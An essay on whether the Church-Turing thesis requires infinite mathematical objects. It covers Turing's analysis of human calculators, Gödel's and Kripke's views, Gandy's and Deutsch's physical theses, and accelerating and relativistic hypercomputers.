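# Does the Church-Turing thesis depend on the existence of infinite mathematical objects?

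## The thesis and the places where infinity appears in it

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine (an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape) can compute every function whose values a person could find by following a finite list of exact instructions. The American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing arrived at it independently in the mid-1930s, before electronic computers existed, and it became a basic claim of the theory of computability. Mathematicians rely on it when they conclude that no method of calculation can solve a particular problem.

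Textbook statements of the thesis refer to functions defined on all the numbers and to machines with endless tapes. Whether accepting the thesis requires accepting that infinite mathematical objects exist depends partly on which thesis is meant, because the name covers more than one claim. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, separate a mathematical thesis, about what a person can compute with paper and pencil, from a physical thesis, about what a person can compute when also allowed any device that physics permits. Other physical theses leave out the person and set limits on what physical systems can compute or do. Church and Turing defended the claim about a person with paper and pencil.

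"Depends" is also ambiguous. Someone might need infinite objects to state the thesis, only to defend it, or only to draw some further conclusion from it.

### Effective methods and Turing machines

Logicians call the kind of method in question "effective", which is a technical term. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) has four conditions:

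1. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each expressed in a finite number of symbols.
2. It produces the result in a finite number of steps, provided nobody makes a mistake.
3. A human being could carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

School long division is an effective method. So is the truth-table test, which shows whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true under every assignment of true and false to its letters. A truth table for a formula with n letters has 2ⁿ rows, so a formula with 100 letters needs about 10³⁰ of them, too many for anyone to write out. The test still counts as effective because a person could complete it in principle.

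Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, replaced this informal notion with an exact one. He compared a person computing a number to a machine with finitely many internal states. A tape divided into squares runs through the machine, and each square is blank or holds one symbol from a finite set. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine what it prints or erases, whether it shifts one square left or right, and which state it enters next. A finite table lists all of these instructions.

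Here is the table of a very small machine, which adds one stroke to a row of strokes.

| State | Scanned square | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | stroke | right | A |
| A | blank | stroke | right | halt |

Suppose the tape has three strokes and the machine starts in state A on the leftmost. It reads the stroke, leaves it unchanged and moves right, then does the same on the second and third squares. The fourth square is blank, so the machine prints a stroke there and halts after four steps, leaving a row of four strokes. With the same two lines of instructions, a row of a million strokes would take a million and one steps.

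*Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a slightly more complex machine that adds two numbers using four working states. It represents each number n by n + 1 strokes, so zero is a single stroke. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four strokes, a gap and five strokes. It erases the first stroke, fills the gap, and then erases one more stroke from the left, leaving eight strokes, which represent 7.

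### Two proposals and one class of functions

*An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (Church, 1936) uses equations instead. It defines a function of positive integers as recursive if some finite set of equations yields exactly one value for every input. We can work out a value only by substituting a particular number for a variable or replacing an expression with one equal to it. For example, the equations d(1) = S(1) and d(S(x)) = S(S(d(x))) define doubling, where S(x) is the number after x. Since 2 is S(1), d(2) is d(S(1)). The second equation turns this into S(S(d(1))), and the first turns that into S(S(S(1))), which is 4.

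Church proposed to identify the effectively calculable functions with the recursive ones. Turing contended that the operations of his machines include all those that people use to compute a number, and he supported this with an analysis of a person calculating by rule. In an appendix to his paper, he outlined a proof that his notion of computability is equivalent to Church's. The converse of the thesis is easy to show, because the table of a Turing machine that halts on every input is an effective method that a person can follow line by line.

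The thesis itself is harder to classify, because it equates an informal notion with a formal one, and logicians still disagree about whether such a claim can be proved. Church proposed it as a definition. The logician Emil Post objected that it was a working hypothesis in need of continual verification, and that calling it a definition hid this. According to a letter by Church, Kurt Gödel found Church's first version "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and he seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's version. Nobody has yet found an effective method for computing a function that Turing machines cannot compute.

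Some machines never stop. For example, if we change the last entry of the small table from "halt" to "A", the machine will print strokes forever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. No Turing machine solves it, as a short proof will show later, so if the thesis is true, no effective method does either. Running the program and watching it is not enough, because although we will find out if it stops, no amount of watching will tell us that it never will.

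The difficulty already appears in very small programs. The "busy beaver" problem is to find the machine of a given size that runs longest before halting when started on a blank tape. Solving it for machines with six states and two symbols would require determining whether one called Antihydra, discovered in June 2024, halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, that means solving a problem like Collatz's, in which one repeatedly applies a simple arithmetical rule and asks where the resulting numbers end up.

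### Where something infinite seems to enter

Infinity appears most visibly in the tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Turing machines describes the tape as infinite to represent unlimited memory, so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because the machine runs out of room. But a run that halts uses only finitely many squares, since the machine moves at most one square per step and so scans at most k + 1 squares in k steps. Boker and Dershowitz describe a machine with a finite tape that adds blank squares whenever the machine tries to go past the end, and this gives the same computable functions. If the tape had a fixed length, the stroke-adding machine would run out of room on a long enough row and would no longer compute "add one" for every number.

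That function is another place where infinity enters. Mathematicians usually treat a function as a set of input-output pairs, here (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and so on without end, whereas the machine that computes it has two lines of instructions. An example in Church's paper suggests what we would lose by keeping the instructions and dropping the set. He considers the problem of finding an effectively calculable function f such that f(n) = 2 exactly when there are positive integers x, y and z with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, and remarks that the problem would be trivial without the demand for calculability. That is true only if a function with the right values exists whether or not anyone knows them, since Fermat's Last Theorem was still decades from being proved and nobody could then have given the value for every n. The thesis also divides functions into those that Turing machines can compute and those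 that they cannot. A function of the second kind has no program that could replace its infinite set of pairs, though it may still have a definition in words.

Larger collections appear when people speak of all programs or all functions. Turing showed how to turn any machine's table into a whole number. His first example, a four-state machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, becomes a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. So there are no more programs than whole numbers. Georg Cantor had proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so Turing machines cannot compute the digits of every real number. This is the quickest argument that uncomputable numbers exist, and the one that relies most on infinity, because it compares the sizes of two infinite collections. Turing's own proof does not need this comparison, and it leads to particular examples of uncomputable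 numbers.

The hardest of these infinities to remove is in the phrase "a finite number of steps", because the definition of an effective method sets no upper limit on that number. In June 2025, a busy beaver researcher who goes by mxdys found a machine with six states and two symbols that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. If N is the value of that tower and M is the value of a tower of N tens, the machine runs for more steps than the value of a tower of M tens. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reported that it is physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation. The run is still finite, so it meets the definition just as a run of four steps does. A cap on the number of steps would not help,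 because even the stroke-adding machine exceeds any cap on a long enough row.

Church noticed a similar difficulty. To calculate a value of a recursive function, one lists the consequences of its equations until the equation that gives the value appears. In a footnote, Church says a reader might object that this is not an effective calculation without a constructive proof that the equation will eventually appear. He answers that such a reader should take "there exists" in the definition in a constructive sense, and he lets the reader decide what counts as constructive.

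### Existence, truth and two kinds of infinity

People who ask whether infinite objects "exist" often conflate object realism with truth-value realism. Object realism is the view that numbers and other mathematical objects exist independently of us, so the number 17 would exist even if nobody had ever counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) calls this view platonism and uses "object realism" for the claim that mathematical objects exist, without the claim that they are independent of us. Truth-value realism is the view that every mathematical statement is determinately true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. For example, Turing's coding of machines as numbers makes "Antihydra never halts" a statement of arithmetic, and a truth-value realist about arithmetic holds that it is determinately true or false even if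 no proof will ever reveal which.

Neither object realism nor truth-value realism entails the other. A philosopher can accept that "there are prime numbers between 10 and 20" is true as mathematicians mean it, yet deny that numbers exist, by explaining its truth without appealing to mathematical objects. Many who reject abstract objects do accept truth-value realism for arithmetic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on platonism. Conversely, numbers might exist while our words do not determine which objects we are talking about, and then some statements could lack a definite truth value. Rejecting object realism therefore does not require rejecting the idea that each program either halts or runs for ever.

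Infinity can also be actual or potential. An actual infinity is a completed collection with infinitely many members, such as the set of all natural numbers. A potential infinity is a process that can always continue, though it never produces a completed infinite collection. Aristotle's example was division. One can always cut a stick again, but one will never have made infinitely many cuts. *Actual and Potential Infinity* (Linnebo and Shapiro 2019) traces the view that infinity is only potential through most of the history of mathematics. As late as 1831, Carl Friedrich Gauss protested against treating the infinite as something completed. Cantor's theory of infinite sets changed most mathematicians' minds later in the century, and Cantor himself argued that a potential infinity can be used rigorously only if an actual one lies behind it. If he was right, replacing a Turing machine's endless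 tape with one that grows does not remove the need for an actual infinity.

Linnebo and Shapiro defend the older notion as coherent and state it with the logical symbols □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". That the numbers are potentially infinite comes to two claims:

□∀m ◇∃n Succ(m, n)

¬◇ ∀m ∃n Succ(m, n)

A merely potential infinity of numbers can be defined by two claims. The first is that, necessarily, every number could have a successor. The second is that in no possible situation does every number already have one. An endless tape violates the second claim when it is applied to squares, since each of its squares already has a next one. A tape that grows on demand satisfies both, because it always has a last square and another could always be added.

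## Turing's argument about a person calculating by rule

A Turing machine is finite by design, except for its tape. Turing modelled it on a person who calculates by rule, and he justified its limits by saying that human memory is necessarily limited. In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person of this kind. Many thousands of people did this job, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis.

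Turing asked which processes can occur when someone computes a number. In his main argument, he describes restrictions that apply to every human calculator and then constructs a machine that works under the same restrictions.

### From the calculator to the machine

People usually calculate on paper, and Turing imagines the paper divided into squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. He assumes that a single strip of squares will do as well as a whole sheet.

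The calculator uses only finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart. In a footnote, Turing treats a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square and measures the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. Any infinite collection of such patches contains pairs that are as close together as we like. This is an odd argument for a finiteness condition, because it relies on sets of infinitely many points and on an infinite supply of ink next to the square. But someone who rejects infinite sets can ignore the footnote and accept the condition simply because people can recognise only so many marks. The condition limits the calculator little, since a row of existing symbols can replace a new one, as the digits of a long numeral do.

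The calculator can also take in only a limited number of squares at once, and Turing calls this limit B. He points out that we cannot tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same. To see more, the calculator must look again, and each newly observed square must lie within L squares of one she has just observed, where L is fixed. Turing argues that what looks like a longer jump, such as turning back to a numbered theorem in a long paper, consists of many small steps. We recognise a theorem's number at a glance only if it is short, so to find Theorem 157767733443477 we would have to compare the figures one by one, perhaps ticking them off in pencil.

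What the calculator does next depends on the symbols in view and on her "state of mind". Someone adding a column of figures, for example, is in one state when she has a 1 to carry and in another when she has nothing to carry. Turing assumes that only finitely many states of mind need to be considered, for the same reason as with symbols: if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that she would confuse them. She can also avoid complicated states of mind by writing more down.

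Finally, the work divides into elementary operations. In each, the calculator either changes one symbol she is observing or moves her attention to other squares within the permitted distance, and her state of mind may change at the same time.

These restrictions leave the calculator with only finitely many possible situations. Suppose that she uses ten digits and a blank, sees three neighbouring squares at once and has 50 states of mind. Three squares can hold 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 arrangements of symbols, so there are at most 50 × 1,331 = 66,550 combinations of a state of mind with what she sees. For each combination we can write a line that gives her next operation and her next state of mind. Together, these lines form the table of a machine with 50 internal states that scans three squares at a time. An ordinary Turing machine scans only one square at a time, but it can visit the three in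 turn, using extra internal states to record the symbols it has already scanned, and it can replace a move of L squares with L moves of one square. It takes more steps than the calculator but reaches the same result.

The values of B and L do not matter, provided they stay fixed however long the calculation becomes. Each condition in the argument sets a finite limit on something, and only the supply of paper and time has no limit. Shagrir, in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, says the argument idealises the calculator by assuming that she never makes a mistake and can have as much finite time and space as she needs to reach the answer. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, likewise describes Turing machines as potentially infinite because of their expanding tape. The analysis therefore requires that more paper could always be supplied, but not an actual infinity of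 it.

Shagrir divides the argument into a claim that every human calculator is subject to these restrictions and a theorem that a Turing machine can compute any function that someone could compute under them. The theorem is fairly easy to prove, by a construction like the one above, so critics have concentrated on the claim about people. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's who later wrote a separate analysis of machines, complained that Turing had argued "much too briefly" that one-dimensional paper is enough.

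### Gödel's objection about states of mind

In a 1972 note, Gödel objected to Turing's assumption that the number of states of mind is finite. He wrote that Turing had disregarded the fact that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". Gödel argued that we understand abstract terms more precisely as we use them, and that we keep learning new ones. He accepted that the number of states of mind may be finite at each stage, but he thought that it might "converge toward infinity" as a procedure continued. If so, a table with a line for every combination would never be complete. His example was how set theorists form stronger and stronger axioms about the existence of infinite sets. He admitted that nobody understood this process well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure, and that doing so would require a substantial advance in our understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics.

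Gödel nevertheless continued to regard Turing's definition as the correct account of mechanical procedures. According to *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022), a study of the note, he thought there might also be finite procedures that are not mechanical, because they depend on understanding what abstract terms mean. Such a procedure would show that people can do more than follow effective methods, but it would not be a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis, since an effective method requires no insight from the person who carries it out.

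The 1936 paper already contains a version of the argument that does not use states of mind. Turing supposes that the calculator stops after every step and forgets her work. To continue later, she needs a note of instructions that enables her to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape then completely determine how far the calculation has got, and we can write them one after the other as a single finite string. Turing assumes that a rule stated in formal logic connects each string with the one before it. A machine can then write out the strings in order until it reaches the required number.

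This answers part of Gödel's objection. Turing sets no limit on the length of the notes, so there may be no limit on how many different ones the calculator could write. But the rule that leads from each string to the next has to stay the same. *Intuition and Ingenuity* reports that the logician Hao Wang made a similar point about the mind. He thought the crucial question was whether the mind develops in a computable way, not how many states it has. If its development is computable, a single machine could modify itself to keep up.

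Stephen Kleene, a former student of Church's, called Gödel's suggestion "pie in the sky". He argued that the instructions of an effective method must be fixed in advance, so that one person can communicate all of them to another before the calculation starts. If Kleene is right, a person who has to invent a new concept halfway through is no longer following the original method. I think this is the better reply because it depends on what a method is and not on any facts about memory. Turing, by contrast, inferred from the limits of the human mind that a person calculating has only finitely many states.

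### Definition, hypothesis or theorem

Turing did not think he had proved the thesis. He wrote that all the arguments anyone could give for it were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The assumptions needed to defend the thesis depend on what kind of claim it is.

Church's proposal to treat the thesis as a definition requires no assumptions about the people who calculate. But a definition gives us no reason to believe that the recursive functions include everything people can calculate by rule, so Church also argued that a function must be recursive if some system of formal logic can prove its correct value for every input. He needed each rule of the system to be a recursive operation, and he obtained this by interpreting "effectively calculable" in that way. Sieg called this step the "stumbling block" in the argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The wording of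 both the definition and the argument involves infinite collections. The definition concerns functions of all the positive integers, and the argument allows a system of logic to have infinitely many axioms.

Post saw his working hypothesis as a claim about the limits of human mathematical power. He thought the thesis called for a psychological analysis of the mental processes involved, and that mathematical proof could not settle it. The evidence for it includes no infinite object, because it consists of methods people have devised, each with finitely many instructions. But the thesis could still turn out to be false, because however many methods we check, someone might devise one that no Turing machine can imitate.

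In 1954, Turing discussed the closely related claim that every systematic method corresponds to a "substitution puzzle", another exactly defined notion. He called this claim "something between a theorem and a definition" and thought propaganda more appropriate to it than proof. In handwritten notes he compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which we understand well enough until someone asks whether it covers coal gas or viruses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the definition is Church's, and that the theorem is that Turing's restrictions on the calculator imply the thesis. The theorem's premises are then these restrictions, all of them finite, and the unlimited supply of paper and time. Proving the thesis this way would also require showing with mathematical certainty that the restrictions apply to every human calculator, which nobody has done.

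Kleene held that the thesis could not be proved because the notion of effective calculability is vague. In 1990 the logician Elliott Mendelson replied that vagueness is not a barrier, since almost everyone accepts the simple argument for the converse of the thesis, which also connects an informal notion with an exact one. His example shows that vagueness alone does not rule out a proof of the thesis, but it does not supply one.

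### Kripke's derivation from the completeness theorem

The philosopher Saul Kripke tried to supply one without relying on Turing's description of the calculator. Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, found it hard to see how that description could yield a proof that meets modern standards of rigour. He proposed to treat a computation as a kind of logical deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the version that he published in 2013, which has four steps:

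1. The steps of a computation follow logically from its instructions. If the instructions are to store 2 in a location and then add 3 to whatever is there, it follows that the location contains 5.
2. First-order logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument. This is the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", where "every" and "some" range over individual objects. Kripke calls the assumption "Hilbert's thesis".
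3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows logically from first-order premises also has a formal proof from them.
4. Turing showed that a machine can find every formula that has such a proof. The machine can therefore search until it finds the formula that gives the value of the function.

Kripke requires only that each step follow from the instructions and be expressible in first-order logic. He assumes nothing about the calculator's eyesight or memory. One objection, in the encyclopedia's entry, is that these requirements are not special to computation, since we can also draw logical consequences from instructions that no calculator could carry out. That seems harmless, because the argument requires only that every computation be a deduction. Hilbert's thesis is the more doubtful premise. Kripke's theorem needs it to cover likely future cases. He said that all contemporary logicians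 believe it, but their agreement does not prove it.

The completeness theorem does bring infinite objects into these premises. In that theorem, a conclusion "follows logically" from a set of statements if it is true in every structure in which those statements are true. Some of these structures are infinite, and the theorem depends on them. For example, an ordering might satisfy three conditions: nothing comes before itself; if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c; and everything comes before something. The natural numbers in their usual order satisfy all three, but no finite, nonempty collection does. If there were only finite structures, the three conditions could never be true together, so a contradiction would count as following from them. But no formal proof derives a contradiction from them, so the completeness theorem would be false.

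Someone who wanted to avoid infinite structures could assume directly that each step of a computation has a formal proof from the instructions. The argument would then need only finite strings of symbols, but part of what Kripke used the completeness theorem to prove would become an assumption.

### The axioms of Dershowitz and Gurevich

Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church’s Thesis*, start from axioms about algorithms in general. They doubted both that Turing's limit on states of mind holds universally and that strings of symbols can represent all the data that an algorithm might use. Put informally, their four axioms are:

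1. An algorithm proceeds in separate steps, and each state determines the next one, if there is a next one.
2. Each state is a structure, meaning a collection of objects with functions defined on them. Only the pattern matters, so replacing the objects by others in the same arrangement makes no difference.
3. There is a fixed, finite list of expressions such that any two states in which these expressions have the same values will change in the same way.
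4. At the start, the algorithm has nothing except its input and basic operations such as addition, multiplication and comparison of numbers.

The finite list of expressions replaces Turing's limit on what the calculator can observe. For example, unless an algorithm is given an operation that checks whether the last entry in a sequence appeared earlier, it must compare entries over many steps, because the number of entries to inspect grows with the sequence.

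By an earlier theorem, every process that satisfies the first three axioms behaves, step for step, like a program with finitely many commands of the form "if this condition holds, change that value". If the program also starts with only basic arithmetic, an ordinary programming language can simulate it, so the program can compute only recursive functions. The axioms place no limits on human senses or memory, but they exclude chance and continuous processes.

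Dershowitz and Gurevich call this a proof of Church's thesis. They point out that anyone who believes in an effective method for a non-recursive function must reject at least one axiom, so the checking that Post demanded can now focus on the axioms. But their argument doesn't settle whether every effective method satisfies the axioms, which is again a question about an informal notion. *Human and Machine Computation* (Szabó 2017) reviews the attempts to axiomatise computability and concludes that a mathematical proof cannot decide the thesis.

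Here the infinite objects are explicit, because every state of a numerical algorithm contains, by definition, all the natural numbers. No step can add or remove objects. The axioms also allow as a state any copy of a state that has the same structure, so the states together may form a proper class, a collection too large to be a set.

The proof uses infinity much less than the axioms do. To imitate an algorithm, Dershowitz and Gurevich keep a list of the values it has assigned so far and look values up as needed. The list is finite at every stage, which suggests that a collection of numbers that grew during the calculation might work equally well, although the axioms as stated do not allow it. The logician Marcin Mostowski's proof of the thesis does start from a potential infinity of numbers.

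## Claims about physical machines that share the name

Turing assumed that at most one symbol changes at a time. This is reasonable for a person, but a machine with many working parts might print any number of symbols at once. So a machine might produce the values of a function even if no effective method exists for computing it.

Many writers have nevertheless used the name "Church-Turing thesis" for claims about machines, or about the physical world as a whole. In 1980, the computer scientist Allen Newell treated the agreement between the definitions of Turing, Church, Post and others as evidence that no machine can compute more than a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis considers this a fallacy. Those definitions were attempts to capture what people can calculate by rule, so their agreement is not evidence about the limits of machines in general.

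### Gandy's Thesis M

Gandy was perhaps the first to distinguish the two claims explicitly. In a 1980 paper, he used the name "Thesis M" for the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a machine can calculate. He argued for it only for discrete, deterministic mechanical devices, which pass from one distinct state to the next without chance. He set out four principles that he thought every such device satisfies, and proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a device satisfying them can calculate.

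Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, illustrate the principles with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It uses a grid of square cells, each of which is either on or off. All the cells change together at each step, according to four rules. For example, a cell that is on goes off if fewer than two of its eight neighbours are on. Put informally, Gandy's principles are:

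1. A collection of possible states, together with a rule that leads from each state to the next, describes the device.
2. A state may consist of parts that themselves consist of parts, but there is a fixed limit on how complex this structure can be.
3. The basic parts come in a limited number of types, and together they determine the state uniquely.
4. What happens to each part depends only on a limited neighbourhood. In the Game of Life, this is the cell itself and the eight cells around it.

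Gandy called the fourth principle "local causation" and thought it the most important. He justified it by assuming that the basic parts of a device have a minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light. For example, light covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. If each step of a device takes that long and no part is smaller than a cubic millimetre, at most about 113 million parts lie close enough to affect a given part during one step. Sieg and Byrnes (1999), in *An abstract model for parallel computations*, contrast this appeal to physics with Turing's appeal to human memory.

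Gandy's theorem is easy to see in the case of the Game of Life. If 1,000 cells are on, only these cells and their neighbours can be on at the next step, so a Turing machine can work out the new pattern by checking at most 9,000 cells, one after another. It works far more slowly than the grid but reaches the same result. The general proof is harder because in some of Gandy's devices any number of parts can act on the same region at once, for example by printing on the same stretch of tape.

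Infinity plays much the same role in this argument as in Turing's. The principles set no limit on the number of parts, and Gandy drew the parts from a potentially infinite stock, but each state contains only finitely many.

Gandy knew that his theorem does not cover some machines. In Newton's physics, a push at one end of a perfectly rigid rod moves the other end at once, however long the rod is, so no limited neighbourhood contains everything that can affect a part of a machine. Gandy wrote that he was sorry his fourth principle did not apply to such machines. He also excluded analogue machines, which work with continuously varying quantities.

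Gandy returned to analogue machines in an unpublished manuscript of 1993, which *Physical Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir 2007) quotes at length. He considered an analogue device that decides, for every program numbered below some limit, whether the program halts. Gandy claimed that nobody could design such a device to always answer correctly without already knowing an upper bound on how long the halting programs run. But anyone who knows such a bound doesn't need the device, because an ordinary computer can run each program for that long, and any program still running will never halt.

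Gandy offered this as a challenge and did not think he could prove it. The physicist Tien Kieu replied that his proposed quantum hypercomputer (a hypercomputer computes what no Turing machine can) would include the bound in its output, with as small a chance of error as its user wanted. Other researchers have criticised his proposal in detail. Copeland and Shagrir regard the question about analogue machines as open.

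### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch wanted to replace the thesis about people with a law of physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), he reinterpreted Turing's functions "which would naturally be regarded as computable" as the functions that a real physical system could compute. His principle is that some universal computer (one that can run any program) operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. The simulation is perfect if, with a suitable program, nobody could tell the computer and the system apart by preparing their inputs and measuring their outputs.

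Deutsch also defined "finite means" as requiring each step to last at least a minimum time. During a step, only a finite part of the machine may move, and its motion may depend only on the state of a finite part. The rule for the motion must have a finite description.

Turing machines do not satisfy the principle in classical physics, even though they operate by finite means. A pendulum, for example, can start from any angle within a continuous range. There are more such angles than finite strings of symbols to write on a tape, so no Turing machine can match the pendulum exactly in every case. This objection uses Cantor's comparison of infinite collections and assumes that physical quantities take a continuous range of values, an assumption that Turing's argument about a person calculating does not require.

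Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. He claimed that it could perfectly simulate every finite physical system that can exist, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he gave no proof. The computer does not contradict the Church-Turing thesis, because it computes exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as Turing machines do. Deutsch gave it an infinite memory, but it only ever uses a finite part of it.

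He considered his principle empirical in the same way as the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. A theory might imply, for example, that a certain device solves the halting problem. We could test this by using an ordinary computer to run the programs that the device had classified as never halting. If one of them halted, the theory would be false.

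Deutsch went so far as to hold that addition is computable only because the laws of physics happen to permit devices that add.

### The modest, bold and super-bold theses

Copeland and Shagrir (2020), in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three physical theses, building on a distinction that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini drew in 2011.

| Physical thesis | Claim |
|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes. |
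| Bold | A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can compute every physical aspect of the behaviour of any physical system. |

"Physical" here covers systems that obey the actual laws of nature, including idealised systems and ones that could exist but do not.

The solar system shows how the claims differ. If the planets are not computing anything, as Piccinini holds, the modest thesis does not apply to them. The bold thesis does apply, and it implies that a Turing machine can predict where each planet will be at any time, as accurately as we like. The super-bold thesis also covers questions about the entire future, such as whether the solar system is stable. A Turing machine might predict every position and still be unable to answer the stability question, just as it can run any program step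 by step without being able to determine whether the program will ever halt.

Thesis M, in the restricted form that Gandy defended, is a version of the modest thesis. Deutsch's principle resembles the bold thesis, which avoids the problem of continuous quantities by requiring only approximation. The bold thesis also matters most for arguments about brains, since it would apply to a brain even if brains do not compute. The super-bold thesis entails the bold one, which entails the modest one. A counterexample to the modest thesis would therefore refute all three, while a counterexample to the super-bold thesis might not refute the other two.

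### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

An accelerating Turing machine completes each step in half the time that the previous step took. If the first step takes one second, the time for n steps is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

seconds, so the machine gets through infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a program halts, it writes 0 on a particular square and then runs the program. If the program halts, the machine returns to the square and replaces the 0 with a 1. After two seconds, the square should show 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever.

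If this description is consistent, then logic alone does not rule out a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. But the accelerating machine is a counterexample to the modest thesis only if the laws of physics allow it, and they do not seem to. If the squares are a centimetre wide and the machine moves one square per step, it would have to move faster than light in its 36th step.

The mathematician Brian Davies designed a series of machines that stays within the limit on speed. Each machine performs one step and, if the program has not yet halted, builds a smaller and faster copy of itself for the next step. This design requires matter to be infinitely divisible, so it violates Gandy's assumption of a minimum size. If the first machine were a metre long and each copy were half the length of the one before, the 35th would be smaller than a hydrogen atom. Davies claimed only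 that his machines were consistent with the physics of 1850.

Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, objects that an accelerating machine could not deliver an answer. In 1954, the philosopher James Thomson imagined a lamp switched on and off infinitely many times in a finite period, and asked whether it would be on or off at the end. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the description doesn't settle this, because it covers only what happens before the end. The description of the accelerating machine likewise doesn't settle whether its square shows 0 or 1 at the end. To read an answer from the square, we need a further assumption, such as that the square changes only when the machine changes it. Müller argues that this assumption leads to a contradiction when the machine runs a different program. If the machine wrote the digits of π on a single square, each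 replacing the one before, then after two seconds the square would have to show the last digit of π, but π has no last digit.

A weaker assumption seems to avoid this problem. We could assume only that a square that stops changing before the end still holds the same symbol at the end. This is enough for the halting problem, where the machine changes the answer at most once, but it doesn't apply to the square with the digits of π, which never stops changing. Müller rejects several other ways to separate the two cases, partly because he thinks a 0 counts as an output only if all the infinitely many steps have caused it. In their discussion of relativistic machines, Copeland and colleagues require only that the machine wrote 0 at the start and that nothing changed it later.

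Some arrangements of space and time that are consistent with general relativity would allow a computer to run forever while an observer elsewhere waits only an hour for the result. These relativistic computers need neither unlimited speed nor unlimited shrinking. Itamar Pitowsky described such a machine in a 1987 lecture. He imagined a mathematician orbiting the earth while his students, then their students and so on, checked Fermat's Last Theorem one case at a time.

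István Németi and his colleagues have proposed the most realistic version, which Copeland and Shagrir's 2019 article in *Communications of the ACM* describes. A computer on Earth runs the program while an observer travels into a slowly rotating black hole. As the observer approaches the hole's outer boundary, clocks on Earth run faster and faster relative to the observer's clock, without limit. If the program halts, the computer sends a signal, which reaches the observer before a certain time. If no signal has arrived by then, the program never halts. According to Németi, an observer on a carefully chosen path would leave the black hole unharmed and could use the answer.

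This machine appears to satisfy Gandy's physical assumptions, since its parts are of ordinary size and its signals travel no faster than light. His theorem does not apply to it because he also assumed that each state follows from the one immediately before it. If the program runs forever, the computer on Earth has no last step, so no state comes immediately before the observer's conclusion.

If such a machine is physically possible and really computes its answer, all three physical theses are false. Whether it computes depends on how computation is defined. It computes under several philosophical accounts, but it does not carry out an algorithm in the classical sense, because a classical algorithm has no stage that comes after infinitely many others. Either way, the machine would not refute the Church-Turing thesis, because an effective method has to reach its result in finitely many steps.

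Whether the machine is physically possible is controversial. Németi and his colleagues say that it conflicts with no accepted scientific principle and that people might even build one. The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton warned that incoming signals could gain enough energy to destroy the observer. The computer might also need an unlimited amount of matter for its memory. Németi and others have proposed solutions to both problems.

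In *SAD Computers and Two Versions of the Church–Turing Thesis*, Button (2009) adds that the computer would almost certainly break down. With a one-in-a-million risk of failure at each step, it would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten million steps and no chance of surviving infinitely many. It could have a chance of surviving infinitely many only if the risk fell towards zero fast enough, and Button expects the risk to rise as the memory grows. If a program never halts, the computer must survive the entire endless run for the observer to learn this from its silence, because a broken computer would be silent too.

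### Random processes and spectral gaps

Random processes could provide a counterexample to the bold thesis even if no machine can complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Church showed in 1940 that no Turing machine can compute an infinite, genuinely random sequence, so if some physical system can produce random 0s and 1s without limit, no Turing machine can simulate it. But a Turing machine can compute any finite part of the sequence. For example, a machine with 1,000 states can print the first 1,000 digits by using one state for each. The counterexample therefore requires an unlimited supply of random digits, and nobody knows whether any physical system can provide one.

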